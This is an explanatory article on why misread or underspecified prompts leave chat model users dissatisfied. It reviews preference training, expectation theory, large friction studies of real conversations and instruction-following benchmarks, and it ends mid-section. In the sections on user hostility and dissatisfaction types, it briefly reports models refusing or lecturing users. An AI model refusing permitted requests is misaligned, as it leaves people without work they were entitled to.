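# Why prompting difficulties make users less satisfied with chat models

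## What a chat model does with a request, and what satisfaction means

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model trained to answer typed requests in a conversation. People use chat models to draft letters, explain code and summarise documents by asking in ordinary language, with no menus or commands to learn. Prompting difficulties begin when the user gets something other than what they meant and has to work out what to type next. Users often complain of misread intent, and researchers disagree about its cause.

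Suppose a user uploads a twelve-page project report and types "a short summary for my boss". The model returns 600 words. The user types "shorter" and gets 120 words, which read well but leave out the cost overrun, the one figure that mattered. The user's text and the uploaded report together make up the prompt. Each message from either side is a turn, so this conversation has had four turns.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

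Developers build a chat model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. A base model might respond with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because it is extending a pattern of questions. It might likewise follow a request for a summary with another such request.

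Instruction tuning comes next. The developer collects example prompts with good replies and trains the model on them, using the same next-token objective as before, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of a request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) described an early and influential version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, known as labelers, and trained the model on good replies to some 13,000 prompts.

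The labelers also ranked model replies, between four and nine at a time, to about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the team trained a second model, the reward model, which gives a reply y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y). Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two replies predicts which one a labeler would choose:

Probability that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

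Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, then makes high-scoring replies more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its instruction-tuned version. In 85% of comparisons, labelers preferred replies from the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained this way, to replies from a base model of the same size.

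Developers of leading models now run many more rounds of training and have added reinforcement learning with rewards based on results that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. A program can count the words in a summary, but it can check whether the summary kept the figure a particular boss needed only if somebody has written that requirement down.

The details of preference training help to explain the 600 words. Customers had written many of the prompts, so the labelers also had to guess what the user meant. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer the user's intent and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The researchers acknowledge that a labeler's reading may differ from what the user meant. Labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A reward model trained on such data will tend to favour responses that fit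 a typical reader's interpretation of the prompt, which may differ from what this user meant.

According to Lambert, preference training tends to make replies longer because people who compare replies quickly often find the longer one more thorough or more trustworthy. The model learns the average preference of many labelers, so its replies can be too long for users who would rather have five lines.

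The standard set-up also scores a single reply to a fixed prompt, and the reply has no effect on what the user sends next. The score for a reply that asks "How short?" therefore doesn't reflect the better summary it might have led to. Developers can also train on longer conversations, but this goes beyond the basic method.

### What the prompt leaves out

The model has the report, six words of instruction and any earlier turns, but no information about the boss or how the boss will use the summary. It still has to decide everything the prompt left open, including how long the summary should be and which figures to include. Researchers use the term underspecification when a prompt leaves out information needed to tell the wanted answer from other reasonable answers. For example, six hundred words and a single paragraph are both short summaries of a twelve-page report. Yang, Shi and colleagues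 (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define underspecification similarly, as an omission of essential requirements that leaves "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors" possible.

People often underspecify when they talk to each other, according to earlier research in linguistics and communication cited in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). A colleague who received the same six words would probably know the boss, or would ask.

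Models fill many of the gaps correctly. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, including travel advice. They left some out of each prompt, gave the prompts to models from 2024 and early 2025, and checked whether the replies met the missing requirements anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. On average, though, accuracy was 22.6% lower than when the prompt stated the requirement.

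Models reliably guessed 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a high-level summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply under some condition, such as a warning about the weather. Models probably do better on format because so many users want the same thing that training has built it in. A cost figure that matters because of who will read the summary seems closer to the weather warning. The experiment concerned prompts that developers write for applications, where one prompt has to serve many occasions, whereas a person in a chat can read the reply and try again.

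A user can try again by rephrasing, which means sending the same request in different words without new information. "Please give me a brief overview for my manager" would be a rephrasing, and it gives the model about as much to go on as before. Repair means correcting the misunderstanding directly, by saying what was wrong or supplying what was missing, as in "Five lines at most, and keep the cost overrun, because she is deciding on the budget." "Shorter" is also a repair, but a limited one, because the user corrects the length without saying what to cut.

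### Quality, satisfaction and confidence

The user's annoyance after the second summary may come from several different judgements, not only from a judgement of the summary itself.

The quality of the answer is how well it does the job. The nearest term in ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), an international usability standard, is effectiveness, defined as the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". The 120-word summary is accurate but incomplete. Satisfaction describes the user's experience, and ISO defines it as the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using a system meet the user's needs and expectations. Expectations are therefore part of satisfaction, and a note to the definition adds that anticipated use can influence satisfaction with actual use.

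Perceived competence is how capable the user judges the model to be, which may differ from its measured capability. Self-efficacy is the user's belief in their own ability to do a task, here with the model's help. A user who spots the missing figure may decide that the model cannot pick out the important parts of a report, and stop using it for reports. Another may decide that they are bad at writing prompts. Both are dissatisfied, but the first has lost confidence in the model and the second has lost self-efficacy. A user who doesn't notice the omission may be satisfied with a poor summary, at least until someone asks about the missing figure.

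Researchers can measure these things separately. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work through three tasks with a chat model. A second language model scored the quality of the finished work from 1 to 5, and the team checked a sample of its scores against human raters. Participants rated the chat model's intelligence, usefulness and ease of use before and after the session. They also answered eight questions on self-efficacy around each task, and after each task they reported whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. None of these scales is called a measure of satisfaction, although the question about expectations comes close to part of the ISO definition.

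Most evidence on satisfaction comes from simpler measures. Rating scales record a numerical score, but the rater isn't always the user. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, had labelers rate, from 1 to 7, the overall quality of replies to other people's prompts. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record reactions to single replies, but only from users who click. Return visits show whether people keep using a product, though some may have no choice. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, can search conversation logs for complaints or repeated requests, but they have to infer the user's feelings from the words. These measures can differ even for the same person. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed people about their experience of chat models, and their explicit ratings correlated only weakly with the sentiment of their answers.

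### Expectation disconfirmation

The best-known theory of how satisfaction forms comes from consumer research. In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), Richard Oliver modelled satisfaction as a function of a consumer's expectations and of expectation disconfirmation, the difference between actual and expected performance. A two-stage field study of people who did and did not receive a flu inoculation supported the model.

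Anol Bhattacherjee adapted the theory to software in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001) and tested it with a survey of online banking users. Bhattacherjee started from the premise that a system's success depends more on continued use than on first use. Users whose experience had confirmed their expectations were more satisfied and found the service more useful. Satisfaction and perceived usefulness both predicted whether users intended to keep using the service.

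The core of the theory fits in two lines. Let E be the performance that the user expected and P the performance that the user perceived, both on the same scale. Then, leaving out a constant,

D = P − E

S = aP + bD, where a and b are both positive.

D is disconfirmation, which is positive when the answer exceeds expectations and negative when it falls short, and S is satisfaction. P has its own term because good performance pleases people even when they expected it. *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* (Tse and Wilton, 1988) reported a laboratory experiment in which perceived performance influenced satisfaction directly, in addition to the effects of expectation and disconfirmation. P is performance as the user perceives it, so it stays high for the user who overlooks the missing cost figure.

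Two users who both rate the same answer 5 out of 7 can differ in satisfaction if one expected a 4 and the other a 6. Disconfirmation is 5 − 4 = +1 for the first user and 5 − 6 = −1 for the second. With illustrative weights of a = 1 and b = 0.5, their satisfaction is 5.5 and 4.5. This one-point gap equals b times the difference between their expectations, whatever the value of a.

Oliver's version adds disconfirmation to the level of expectation instead of the level of performance. The two versions are equivalent as long as D is exactly P − E. Since P = E + D, the rule in the example becomes S = E + 1.5D, which again gives 5.5 and 4.5. Although E now has a plus sign, raising expectations lowers satisfaction when P is fixed, because each extra point of expectation adds 1 through E and subtracts 1.5 through D.

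However, perceived performance may itself depend on expectations. Someone who has heard that a model is excellent may read the same summary more generously and give it a 6. High expectations would then raise satisfaction through P while lowering it through D, and we can't tell from the formula alone which effect is larger. Morabito and colleagues are among those who question how well the theory fits chat models.

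### Four views of the cause

Researchers have offered four explanations of why an exchange like the one about the summary goes wrong and leaves the user dissatisfied.

- Chat models follow instructions poorly, so a request for something short can still produce 600 words.
- Requests leave out too much, and even a perfectly obedient model could drop a figure that the user never mentioned.
- Users expect the wrong things of a chat model, such as a grasp of what their boss cares about, and judge an ordinary answer as a failure.
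- Neither side can check what the other understood, so the misunderstanding comes to light only once the summary has gone wrong.

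## How often requests go wrong and what users do next

All four explanations have to fit what happens in real conversations. The largest recent study of these is Stanford University's *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), in which Shao, Zhao and colleagues analysed a random sample of 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer website for Anthropic's chat model Claude. The conversations took place between April 25 and May 9, 2026, on free and paid plans. The sample excludes Claude Code and Claude Cowork, in which the model works as an agent.

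### Friction in half of conversations

The Stanford researchers never saw the conversations. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic analysed them with its own tool, Clio, in which a language model answers set questions about each conversation. The researchers wrote most of the questions and received only totals for clusters of similar conversations. One question was whether the conversation contained "a moment of friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment" between the user and Claude. If the answer was yes, the model also described what went wrong and how the user responded, identified the main source of the friction, and classified it as productive, unproductive or mixed.

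Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7% of conversations. They define friction broadly, as any event that impedes or slows a user's progress towards a goal, and they counted unmet expectations and rounds of clarification as well as wrong answers. The exchange about the report summary would probably count once the user typed "shorter", even if the next version had been perfect. The figure is therefore not a failure rate, nor is it a rate of dissatisfaction, since none of the questions covered how satisfied the user was.

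The labelling model also assigned the friction to the user, to Claude or to both.

| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User | 19.4% | 9.6% |
| Model | 38.6% | 19.2% |
| Both, compounding each other | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Almost all the friction on the user's side came from underspecified requests (18.8%), and the remaining 0.6% came from users with adversarial aims. On the model's side, the main sources were limits on what Claude could do (28.5%) and hallucination (8.3%), in which a model states something false as fact. In the compounding cases, a vague request led to a wrong interpretation.

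Underspecification therefore played a part in about 61% of the conversations with friction, or 30% of all conversations. The same table can also be added up to show that the chat model played a part in about 81% of the conversations with friction. Both figures depend on how the labelling model distinguished a user's omission from a chat model's misreading. Its instructions gave an underspecified prompt as an example of a user fault and misinterpreted intent as an example of a model fault. "A short summary for my boss" could count as either, depending on how much a good assistant should have guessed.

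### How a vague request and a wrong guess build on each other

Most prompts leave a lot unspecified. Shao and colleagues had the labelling model rate how specific each user's language was, from 1 to 6. The average score was 2.74, and the most common was 2, meaning a general direction with some context but little precision. Users were only somewhat more specific when the stakes were high, with scores averaging 1.21 times those for trivial, easily reversed tasks.

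The two errors can compound, as in the summary for the boss. The user doesn't state a purpose, so the model assumes one, such as giving a general overview of the project, and doesn't mention it. The user can see that 600 words is too long but can't see the assumption, so they ask for "shorter", which doesn't correct it. The model then condenses its overview and leaves out the cost overrun as one detail among many.

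By this point the conversation contains two summaries written for the wrong purpose, and the user has corrected only their length. The model bases its next reply on all of this text, and models tend to stick with a wrong first guess, for reasons that fall under the view that they follow instructions poorly. The user's third message will also depend on whether they blame the model's ability or realise that they never told it what the summary was for.

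Starting with a rough request and correcting the output can take less work than writing a full specification, and people sometimes learn what they want by seeing output that isn't right. Shao and colleagues compared topics by how often friction arose and how often it was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, refinement or better output. They found that 33.0% of topics, including software debugging, brand identity and music creation, scored high on both. These topics accounted for 40.8% of the tasks with serious or hard-to-reverse consequences.

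### What users try, and how it turns out

Users took active steps to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Shao and colleagues classified the responses by hand, using an existing scheme for how people deal with failures of grounding, the process of establishing that two parties have understood each other. Repair was the most common response, at 49.7% (coincidentally also the overall friction rate). Another 22.3% reformulated the request. Only 0.8% started again within the same chat, but Clio could not follow users who opened a new one. Other users asked questions to check for a misunderstanding, which the researchers call disambiguation. The rest accepted the model's version or dropped the subject.

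Among the broader strategies, disambiguation led to productive outcomes most often, in 67.1% of cases, followed by repair at 61.8%. Some narrower strategies had higher rates. Friction was productive in 81.5% of the conversations where users challenged the model's reasoning, 80.3% where they asked for something simpler and 76.8% where they corrected a factual error.

Reformulation led to unproductive outcomes more often than the other categories did. When users changed only the wording, which is the closest match to rephrasing, the outcome was unproductive in 19.8% of cases. The figure was 40.4% for reformulations after an image was removed. The remaining 80.2% of wording-only cases should not be compared with repair's 61.8%, because it includes mixed outcomes, in which users made some progress but with significant drawbacks. The broader reformulation category also includes users who gave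 the model new information by pasting the text of a web page it could not open or by uploading a screenshot.

The ranking of strategies may be unreliable because a language model labelled the conversations, and Shao and colleagues checked its labels on very few of them. For each question, they took ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and compared their own labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. At first, the labels agreed 56% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the questions until agreement on the same ten conversations reached 100%, so the final score partly measures how well they had fitted the questions to those examples. Even ten correct labels on new conversations would prove little, since a labeller with 74% accuracy would get all ten right about one time in twenty. Privacy rules also prevented the researchers from checking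 the labels on the Claude.ai conversations. They expect that the model misclassified only a small number of conversations, but their validation was too small to show this.

The definition of a productive outcome may also favour some strategies. It includes friction that leads to clarification, so a user who asks a clarifying question and gets a clear answer has partly met the definition, even if the task doesn't get done.

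Users also choose strategies to suit their problems. Someone who corrects a factual error already knows the right answer and can point to the mistake, while someone who rewords a request may not know what went wrong, or may be asking for something the model cannot do in any wording. Repair could therefore seem to work better only because people use it on easier problems. To test this, researchers would have to start from the same failed exchanges and randomly assign users to reword or repair.

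### Do angry complaints get fixed?

Some users swear at the model when a request goes wrong. The company Searchable analysed 8 million messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026, according to *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report from 24 Канал. About a third of users had sworn at or insulted a chat model, according to a Taiwanese report, *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026). Ignored instructions, wrong or invented answers and misread requests accounted for 52% of the hostile messages. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture from the model.

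Users got their problem resolved 24% of the time when they used insults and 35% when they did not. *Stop swearing at ChatGPT* (Caddy, 2026) presents the research as a sign that rudeness could be making answers worse. It may be, but the two rates don't show this, because people are more likely to swear after several failed attempts, when the problem is probably a hard one. An insult also takes up a message that could have held a correction. Like a rephrasing, "This is useless" tells the model that something is wrong but not what.

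Users' anger is a poor measure of how often requests go wrong. Shao and colleagues' labelling model rated the user as rude in 0.9% of conversations, although about half contained friction. This low rate is consistent with a third of users having been hostile at some point. If each conversation had an independent 0.9% chance of rudeness, about a third would have been rude at least once after 45 conversations. In the Claude sample, users were blunt in 81.5% of conversations, making terse requests with no softening language.

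### Misread requests and exchanges that never converge

Clio can label a conversation as friction, but it has no report from the user on whether the job got done. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that links a ChatGPT conversation to a short report by the user on its purpose, its outcome and their satisfaction from 1 to 5. In a two-week pilot, 26 college students submitted 206 reports, and the researchers could retrieve the conversations for 194 of them. They counted a conversation as a failure only when the student's comments or rating indicated that the goal had not been met.

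By that standard, 23.1% of the conversations failed, although average satisfaction was high at 4.19. Failed conversations averaged 3.02, compared with 4.54 for the others. In a third of the failures (15 of 45), the model misinterpreted what the student was asking. One student pasted in a quoted passage for grammatical analysis and was annoyed that the model didn't recognise it as a quotation.

In another ten conversations, the student kept prompting and never got a usable result. Ojewale and colleagues call this nonconvergence, and it had the lowest average rating of any type of failure, 2.60. One student who wanted small changes to some commands kept getting entirely new ones, and eventually switched to another programming language. Conversations with factual errors averaged 3.57. The researchers suggest that some students only partly noticed these errors, whereas repeated failures to get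 a working result are obvious.

Conversations with at least one follow-up prompt failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% for those with a single exchange. Ojewale and colleagues read extended interaction as a sign of difficulty. A bad first answer gives users a reason to write again, so failure may lead to longer conversations rather than the reverse. Length can also reflect the task. In the Claude sample, conversations about high-stakes work were nearly twice as long as those about trivial tasks, and friction in such work was often productive. The students also reported only conversations they thought worth reflecting on, so the reported failure rate of 23.1% may be well above or below the rate across all their conversations.

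Coding conversations show a similar decline with length. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, studied 378 conversations of more than one exchange from WildChat and another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. A language model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, estimated satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. Satisfaction varied with the task:

- Questions about databases scored 3.99, the highest of any task. Such questions tend to have well-defined answers.
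- Design work, such as planning a tool or an algorithm, averaged 3.22.
- Writing code to a user's requirements averaged 2.94.
- Fixing a faulty software configuration scored 2.69, the lowest. The model usually needs details of the user's own machine, and the user finds out at once whether the fix works.

Satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer, and bug fixing took up a larger share of tasks. It made up between 11.5% and 15.1% of tasks in conversations of two to four exchanges, but 25.5% at five exchanges and 27.5% at six. Satisfaction rarely recovered from low to high.

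Zhang and colleagues also mapped how each message depended on earlier ones. In 59 conversations, the user kept returning to the same starting point instead of building on the last reply. About 18 of these ended with low satisfaction in two successive exchanges. Typically, the user disliked the first answer, tried different versions of the request, and left when these failed too. This is the study's most direct evidence on rephrasing, but it comes from a small number of cases.

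A model estimated the satisfaction scores, and no user in the study supplied a rating. Human reviewers agreed with the estimates in over 87% of the cases they checked. However, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o tended to give higher scores than human annotators did on a separate set of 112 conversations. The logs also come from older models, many from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so the differences between tasks may have shrunk or otherwise changed since then.

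### The earlier record on GPT-3.5

*Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the oldest and most detailed account of what annoys users. The researchers asked people to pick out replies that had disappointed them from their recent ChatGPT conversations. Participants said what was wrong with each reply, rated their dissatisfaction from 1 to 10, and described what they did next.

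The abstract reports 511 disappointing replies from 107 people, but the results cover only 377 replies from 94 people. The researchers removed conversations that were more than 30 days old, were poorly remembered, were meant as tests, or used a version other than GPT-3.5. Participants could assign a reply to more than one of seven types of dissatisfaction, which the researchers had drawn from 59 earlier papers.

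| Type of dissatisfaction | Share of all complaints | Average severity (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Misread intent, instructions or context | 32.2% | 5.56 |
| Too general or unoriginal | 20.5% | 5.09 |
| Format, length, tone or attitude | 20.3% | 6.14 |
| Inaccurate or inconsistent information | 15.9% | 6.52 |
| Unclear reasoning behind the answer | 5.2% | 4.81 |
| Refusal to answer | 5.2% | 6.37 |
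| Unethical, harmful or biased content | 0.8% | 6.25 |

Misread intent was the most frequent complaint, accounting for 168 of the 522 complaints (32.2%) and applying to about 45% of the 377 replies. It often accompanied other complaints. Inaccuracy was the most severe complaint, but the researchers report a statistically significant difference in severity only between inaccuracy and answers that were too general.

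MonitrLLM appears to show the opposite ordering, with conversations containing factual errors rated higher than those with misread requests, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues' participants rated a single reply they had already judged inaccurate, while the students rated a whole conversation that might contain one wrong section number among many useful answers. In both studies, misreading was the most common specific complaint. Kim and colleagues asked only for disappointing replies, so we cannot estimate from their data how often replies disappointed people.

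Participants also rated how well what they did next worked, again from 1 to 10. Specifying what they wanted scored highest, at 6.04, and was also the most common tactic, with 183 uses. Reusing the prompt with little or no change scored 4.04. Among the ways of specifying what they wanted, format conditions such as "make it shorter" scored 6.45 and more detailed instructions scored 6.25. Asking for "more" or "another" scored only 3.06.

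Repair did not always beat rephrasing in this study. Specifying intent is one form of repair, and pointing out or correcting an error is another. Users who did the latter rated the result only 4.19, hardly more than when they reused the prompt. GPT-3.5 may have lacked the knowledge to do better after being told an answer was wrong. Correcting a factual error worked far better in the Claude conversations of 2026, where 76.8% of cases had productive outcomes. The change may reflect better models, but one study used users' ratings and the other a model's labels, which are not comparable enough to measure it. In both studies, messages that gave the model something new to work with had better results.

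Kim and colleagues report that 72% of dissatisfactions remained unresolved. In the results, this figure covers all dissatisfactions, including the 34% or so in which users made no further attempt, although the abstract could be read as giving the failure rate only for cases where users tried something. When users did try a tactic, they resolved 58% of cases, and 67% when they specified their intent.

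These numbers are not quite consistent. If users tried something in 66% of cases and succeeded in 58% of those, they resolved about 38% overall, but the paper reports 28%. Double counting may explain the difference, since the paper's diagrams count a reply more than once if it involved several complaints or tactics. On either figure, most of the disappointments stayed unresolved, and in a large share of those, users gave up without another attempt.

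### What rephrasing costs

A user who rephrases a failed request assumes that the wording was the problem, but each failed attempt makes this less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all failures come from poor wording and half from missing information, and that each rephrasing fixes 60% of the remaining wording failures but none of the others. The first rephrasing then works 30% of the time. About 71% of the remaining failures come from missing information, so a second rephrasing works only 17% of the time and a third only 8%. A user who also supplies the missing information could fix failures that rephrasing alone cannot.

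Students in the MonitrLLM pilot sent an average of 6.1 messages in failed conversations and 3.1 in successful ones, with medians of 4 and 2. Some students whose conversations failed then did the work themselves. One reported that the model had made the code for a data analysis more complicated than necessary, and ended up writing it without help.

Counting messages understates users' effort, because before each new attempt they have to read the reply, work out what is wrong with it and guess how the model interpreted the request. This is harder for people who know little about how language models work. In Kim and colleagues' data, these users reused their prompts in 14.5% of their responses to disappointing replies, compared with 6.1% for knowledgeable users. They also rated the results of reusing prompts lower, at 2.37 out of 10 compared with 5.06. These average ratings come from only 19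 and 16 cases, though the difference was statistically significant.

Repeated failure also makes people less willing to try again. After a long coding session, one student in the MonitrLLM pilot decided it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting" and stopped. Another got frustrated and "resorted to simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well". That student's later conversations would probably have less friction and get better ratings, because the student had stopped asking for the things that went wrong.

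## The view that models do not follow instructions well enough

Suppose the user with the twelve-page report had put every requirement in the first message: "Summarise this for my boss in five lines at most. Keep the cost overrun, name the supplier, use no bullet points and end with the decision she has to make." A competent colleague could do this without asking any questions. The model returns five good lines that never name the supplier. When the user points this out, the model adds the name but turns the summary into a bulleted list.

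On this view, users mostly ask clearly enough, but the model ignores part of the request, changes it or stops following it. If this is right, models should fail even when the prompt contains all the information needed for the answer, and researchers can test whether they do.

### Checking replies with a program

Researchers test instruction following with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Many benchmarks use constraints that a short program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Zhou and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with IFEval. According to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one or more of 25 types of checkable instruction.

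Researchers often report two scores for such tests, as in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). The score per instruction is the share of all instructions that the model followed, and the score per prompt is the share of prompts for which it followed every instruction. The summary without the supplier follows four of the user's five instructions, so it scores 80% per instruction and zero per prompt. The prompt score matches the user's experience more closely, because they have to write again even if the model missed only one instruction.

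Some instructions are much harder for models to follow than others. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included a title every time and the required keywords 98% of the time, but it met a specific character count only 62% of the time. Models produce text in tokens, which probably makes characters hard to count.

Leading models now score close to the maximum on IFEval, as Xu, Chen and colleagues note in *ComplexIF* (2026). They may have become better at following instructions in general, or only at following the 25 types of instruction in the test. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues checked this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) with IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new types of constraint. They found that most models had overfitted, doing well on a small set of familiar constraints without acquiring the general skill.

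IFBench scores have risen since then. On *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, the company's comparison of two newer models, uses an index of ten tests that does not include IFBench.

### How small error rates add up

A model can follow nearly every instruction and still fail many prompts. If it follows each instruction with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all k instructions in a prompt with probability pᵏ. For ten instructions at 97% each, this is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%.

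| Success rate per instruction | All of 3 | All of 5 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 97% | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

The share of replies that follow all ten instructions depends on how often failures occur in the same reply. For a model that follows each instruction 97% of the time, that share would range from 70%, if no two failures ever fell in the same reply, to 97%, if the model always failed all ten instructions together. Assuming that failures are independent gives 74%, which is close to the worst case.

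In their 2025 paper on the IFScale benchmark, Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked how many instructions a model can follow at once. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models short writing tasks with one to twelve constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, met every constraint in fewer than half of its replies once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

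Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always fail together. Planning before writing made no difference, and letting a model correct its reply or try five times helped it meet only one or two more constraints.

However, the simple formula doesn't fit the pooled results. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, while the formula gives less than 0.1% (0.41⁸) for all eight. The pooled figure mixes strong and weak models, and a few strong ones probably account for most of the complete successes.

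In the part of Xu and colleagues' benchmark that a program can score, a simulated user states one to three constraints over four to ten turns, and the final reply has to meet them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 14 models, passing 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Most models' pass rate with three constraints was about a third of their rate with one. If failures were independent, a model that passed 41% of tasks with one constraint would keep only 17% of that rate (0.41²) with three. The observed drop is smaller, possibly because the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once in eight tries, which removes the hardest combinations.

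The same experiment counts against forgetting as the explanation. Models did no worse in ten-turn conversations than in four-turn ones, and they broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. Forgetting may matter in longer conversations. Xu and colleagues cite another benchmark, SEQUOR, in which accuracy fell over 50-turn conversations.

Extra instructions lower the scores of strong models much less when each instruction applies to its own part of a document. In *LIFT* (2026), each step up in the number of constraints per section lowered GPT-5.5's score by 1.5%, Kimi K3's by almost nothing, and the small model GPT-5 nano's by 5.5%.

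Compounding also matters less to chat users who write short prompts. Developers write much longer instructions for agents. Those in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly. A chat user's instructions reach that size mainly when the user adds requirements during the conversation.

### When the request arrives in pieces

For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces called shards. One instruction is a word problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards add the rate, the target and the melting.

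A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. At each turn it chose the shard that best fitted the conversation, reworded it to sound natural and revealed nothing else. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. A model that has been given the rate and the target but not the melting may answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because melting leaves Jay with a gain of only 12 snowballs an hour.

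The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks and compared three ways of giving them the same information: the original instruction, all the shards in one message as a bulleted list, and one shard per turn. GPT-4.1 was among the strongest models:

| Task | Original instruction | All shards in one message | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
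| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Laban and colleagues summarise the effect of splitting an instruction across several turns as a fall in score from 90% to 65%. These figures fit the best models on the four tasks with right or wrong answers, where GPT-4.1 averages 94% with the original instruction and 63% with one piece of it per turn. Across all models and tasks, the average loss is 39% of the original score.

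In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. But both models translated a document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when it arrived all at once. Each new piece of a document adds sentences to translate but leaves the earlier translation correct, whereas the news about melting changes Jay's whole answer.

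### The same request in other words

The bulleted version also measures sensitivity to wording, because it contains the same information as the original in a different form. On average, models kept 95.1% of their original score. The weakest models kept between 86% and 92%, and several of the strongest lost almost nothing.

Scores on some individual tasks changed more than these averages, in both directions. GPT-4o fell from 42.1 to 32.2 at describing tables, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 45.6 to 53.3. The order of constraints seems to matter little. Vasileva shuffled them in each prompt and found almost no relation between a constraint's position and whether the model met it.

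Wording can matter more when a model has to retrieve documents before answering. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that breaking a question into conversational pieces changed which documents the search returned, even when the meaning stayed the same.

Users can easily overestimate the effect of wording, because models pick each token partly at random. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same complete instruction ten times, its good and bad runs differed by an average of 17.8 points. Someone who rewords a request and gets a better answer may therefore credit the new wording for an improvement that was due to chance.

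### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues used repeated runs to ask whether models in the piecemeal conversations had become less able or less consistent. From the ten scores for each instruction they calculated:

Average performance = the mean of the ten scores

Aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores

Unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

Aptitude is how a model performs when a conversation goes well, and unreliability is how much its good and bad runs differ. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the complete instruction, but in only six when it gets the instruction in pieces, its average score falls from 100 to 60. Its aptitude stays at 100, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

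In the experiment, aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. When models received an instruction in pieces, one per turn, the best and worst runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart. The researchers concluded that models lose reliability much more than ability.

The choice of measure makes that conclusion more likely. On a task with a right or wrong answer, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten still has an aptitude of 100, so even a very large drop in performance may not lower aptitude. Still, the result shows that models can often do the task, which gives a user good reason to start again.

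Reducing the randomness doesn't solve the problem. At a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely token, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 points for complete instructions but stayed at around 30 points for instructions given in pieces. Runs still differ slightly at this setting, and one changed word in an early reply can alter everything after it.

### Why a wrong first guess persists

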